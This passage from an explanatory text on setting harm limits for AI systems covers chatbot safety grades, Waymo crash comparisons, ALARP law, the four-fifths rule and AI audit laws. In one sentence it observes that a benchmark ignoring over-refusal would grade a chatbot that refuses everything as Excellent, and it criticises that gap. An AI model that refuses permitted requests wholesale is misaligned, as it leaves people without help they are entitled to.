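MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for 15 systems. None is Excellent, four are Very Good, eight are Good, two are Fair and one is Poor. The Very Good systems include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small Gemma 2 9b, while GPT-4o is graded Good. Developers have since replaced all these 2024 models with much more capable ones, so the grades are of little use to someone choosing a chatbot now. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a wider programme that would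 include a risk label and a testing service for developers.

The grades also differ by language. Gemma 2 9b is Very Good in English but Good in French, while Mistral Large with an added filter is Good in English and Very Good in French. The French results also list three systems, including a version of xAI's Grok 3, whose developers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out their results, and a limit cannot protect people from systems whose developers can decline the test.

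AILuminate does not test for bias, because MLCommons considers that doing so requires longer conversations than the benchmark's single prompts. A chatbot's grade could therefore improve while the chatbot became more dangerous for some users. Suppose the reference rate is 1%, and a chatbot breaks the rules in 1% of its answers for all users. An update cuts the rate to 0.2% for 90% of users but raises it to 3% for the rest. The overall rate falls to 0.48%, and the grade improves from Good to Very Good. The benchmark also does not measure over-refusal, so a chatbot that refused every request would be graded Excellent.

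### Safer than a human driver

Comparing an AI system with humans works best when humans do the same job under similar conditions and somebody records the harm they cause. Driving comes fairly close to this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were down by 95%, with about 3 instead of the 58 expected from human drivers.

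The company also breaks down crashes with injuries by type.

| | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Every kind of road user in the table is safer, but some other results are less certain. For example, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, against 13 expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

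A group's share of the remaining crashes can rise even when its risk falls. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of driverless crashes, explains that a type of crash whose rate falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of all crashes. Waymo has far fewer front-to-rear crashes per mile than expected from human drivers, but the reduction is smaller than for crashes overall. They therefore make up almost half of Waymo's crashes with injuries, compared with only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. An auditor who looked only at shares could wrongly conclude that Waymo had increased the risk of front-to-rear crashes.

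The human injury crash rate is partly an estimate, because Waymo adjusts it upwards to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% rather than 82%, which is still very large. The comparison also excludes motorways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Deaths are harder to compare than injuries. US drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause only about three over the distance Waymo has driven.

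Evaluators also have to choose which human drivers to compare a system with. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, many of which have automatic safety features. These figures imply that the newest cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. The choice hardly matters for Waymo because its lead over both groups is so large, but it would determine whether a system with a small lead counts as safer than human drivers. A driverless car with 10% fewer injury claims than drivers in general would still have more than human drivers of the newest cars.

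The published figures do not show whether every kind of pedestrian benefits. Suppose wheelchair users were hurt in 4 of Waymo's 7 pedestrian crashes, but would have been hurt in only 2 of the 93 expected from human drivers. Their risk would have doubled even though total pedestrian crashes fell by 93%. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a company can check for it only if it records who was hurt.

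The existing process is often a poor standard for decisions about people, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers for bias. A model slightly less biased than the caseworkers could meet that standard and still treat people unfairly. The comparison is more useful as a minimum, since replacing a process with one that does more harm to some group needs a very good reason.

### As low as reasonably practicable

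Since 1974, British workplace safety law has required employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a mine, the courts had already interpreted this phrase to mean taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer therefore can't stop at a fixed rate of harm if a cheap precaution would make work safer.

In the Child Benefit case, a check of employment records cleared some claimants after HMRC had stopped their payments. Under a test of what was reasonably practicable, HMRC would have had to ask why it couldn't check those records first. A limit of 1% of all families would not have raised that question, because the wrongful suspensions affected only about 0.1%.

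Judging changes by their cost per harm prevented can make protecting a small group look too expensive. Suppose one change costs £100,000 and prevents 1,000 wrongful suspensions across the country, or £100 per suspension. Another costs the same and prevents 10 in Northern Ireland, or £10,000 per suspension. An agency could reasonably make only the first change, and total harm would fall while people in Northern Ireland remained at higher risk.

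Safety regulators deal with this by also limiting the risk to each individual. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, suggests that an industrial activity should not normally expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Regulators consider the cost of reducing risks below that limit, but an activity that exceeds it is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, however expensive a remedy would be. A welfare office could similarly set a maximum rate of wrongful investigations for every group, then look for affordable ways to lower the rate further.

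### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit on unequal treatment comes from US employment law. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted guidelines for tests and other ways of selecting workers. If a group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treated this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure put that group at a substantial disadvantage.

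Suppose an employer hires 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. The ratio of the hiring rates is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, so the employer fails the test. The rejection rates are 70% and 50%, and their ratio is 1.4, or 0.71 with the smaller number on top. Both comparisons suggest a problem here, but they can disagree when an employer accepts nearly everyone, as they did for the fraud model that did not flag 92% of honest people in one group and 98% in the other.

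An employer can also pass the rule while making one group worse off. If selection rates change from 45% and 50% to 44% and 55%, the employer hires more people overall and passes because the ratio is exactly 0.8, but the first group's rate has fallen. The employer who hired 30% and 50% could also pass by levelling down, cutting the better-off group's rate to 37.5% and hiring 125 fewer people.

The ratio doesn't account for sample size either, but the guidelines did. Regulators could disregard a large difference if it was based on small numbers, and could act on a smaller one if it was both statistically and practically significant.

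The four-fifths rule was not a quota or a guarantee of legality. An employer who fell below four-fifths could still defend a test as job-related and necessary for the business. An applicant could then win by showing that the employer had refused to use an equally good alternative with less adverse impact. Courts did not have to follow the rule and often relied on statistical significance instead. Rismani and colleagues note that AI developers use the 80% figure as a rule of thumb, but it has no special legal or scientific authority for a medical model or a chatbot.

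US policy on adverse impact has since changed. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which holds employers responsible for practices with unjustified unequal effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) describes the decision as a final rule.

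Disparate-impact liability remains in force after the vote, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and only Congress can remove it. Workers can still sue, and employers still have a reason to compare selection rates, but they no longer have a common starting point for deciding which differences to investigate.

### What laws require evaluators to measure

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. Its instructions for the audit are unusually precise. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

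The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might use the audit in a lawsuit. The law also doesn't take into account whether candidates were qualified, so an audit compares selection rates but not true positive rates.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered more kinds of decision, including loans, housing and healthcare. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required most organisations using high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year. Those assessments had to describe the measures used to evaluate performance, but the law didn't specify which measures to use or set a numerical limit. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on broader changes.

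The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, welfare, credit and policing, to test them against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. It leaves the numbers to the developer. Developers must check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and document accuracy, where appropriate for the specific groups the system is meant to be used on. They must also reduce risks as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk acceptable. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. The European and Colorado rules are both under revision, so evaluators need to check which duties apply when they start a test.

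The UK's proposals of November 2026 would require independent tests of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. A code of practice would set standards, and a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules, according to the Home Office. The announcement gives no maximum error rate or gap between groups. The code will need to set such a limit, or at least a way to choose one, so the watchdog can tell when a force has failed.

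### Disclosure instead of a limit

Some researchers think a general limit would be a mistake for AI models that people can use for almost anything. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) decline to prescribe outcomes such as a ratio of at least 80%. They argue that what is fair depends on how a model is used, which its developer often can't foresee. Instead, they want companies to gather and disclose the information that others need to find and correct unfairness.

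They divide the work between providers, which make a model available, and deployers, which build it into a product or use it in their own operations. Providers would study how their training choices affect fairness later, and disclose which companies use their models and for what. If several employers use the same model, this disclosure would help auditors find applicants whom all of them reject. Deployers would disclose how they personalise answers, how people use the product, and which social groups those people belong to. Some of this information could go only to auditors, since revealing that someone is gay or a non-citizen could endanger them.

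Deployers would also test systems before and after release, on real and artificial data, using both their own staff and outsiders. A test with invented prompts might find that a model writes worse references for women, but only evidence from actual use would show whether employers noticed and corrected the references.

There is a good argument for this flexibility. A limit on the number of racist phrases a model produces could make it less useful to people trying to undo discrimination. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to help lawyers find old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes. Researchers also know too little about how bias in a general model carries over to the products built on it, so a provider could meet a numerical limit without making those products any fairer.

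But disclosure works only if companies comply and somebody acts on what they disclose. Raman, Shen and colleagues point out that public audits have sometimes led companies to improve their products, but accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability. In New York, for example, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, but employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and outsiders can't easily tell who is breaking it.

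Governments can also withdraw disclosure rules. On the day the EEOC voted against the four-fifths rule, it dropped a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of companies to report the demographics of their workforces, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). Those reports covered employees rather than applicants, so they could not show selection rates, but they could help regulators find employers worth investigating.

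The case against fixed limits is much weaker for an organisation that knows exactly how it will use a system. A welfare office, for example, knows what an investigation involves and whom it may affect. If it waits for the results before deciding what is acceptable, it will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieves. To avoid this, it can publish its limits before the test, along with its reasons for them and what it will do if the system exceeds them. It might review the system after a small breach and suspend it after a large one.

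The police face-search results show how this could work. Suppose the police had decided beforehand that, in every ethnic group, the tool must find at least 95% of people who are on file and return false matches in no more than 3% of searches for people who are not. At a threshold of 0.80, the tool would meet both limits overall, but its false match rates for Asian people (4.0%) and Black people (5.5%) would exceed the 3% limit. At 0.90, it would find fewer than 95% of the Black and White people on file. Of the five thresholds in the published comparison, only 0.85 would meet both limits in every group. Someone who thought 3% too lenient, or 95% too strict, could argue for a different limit and see which thresholds it would rule out.
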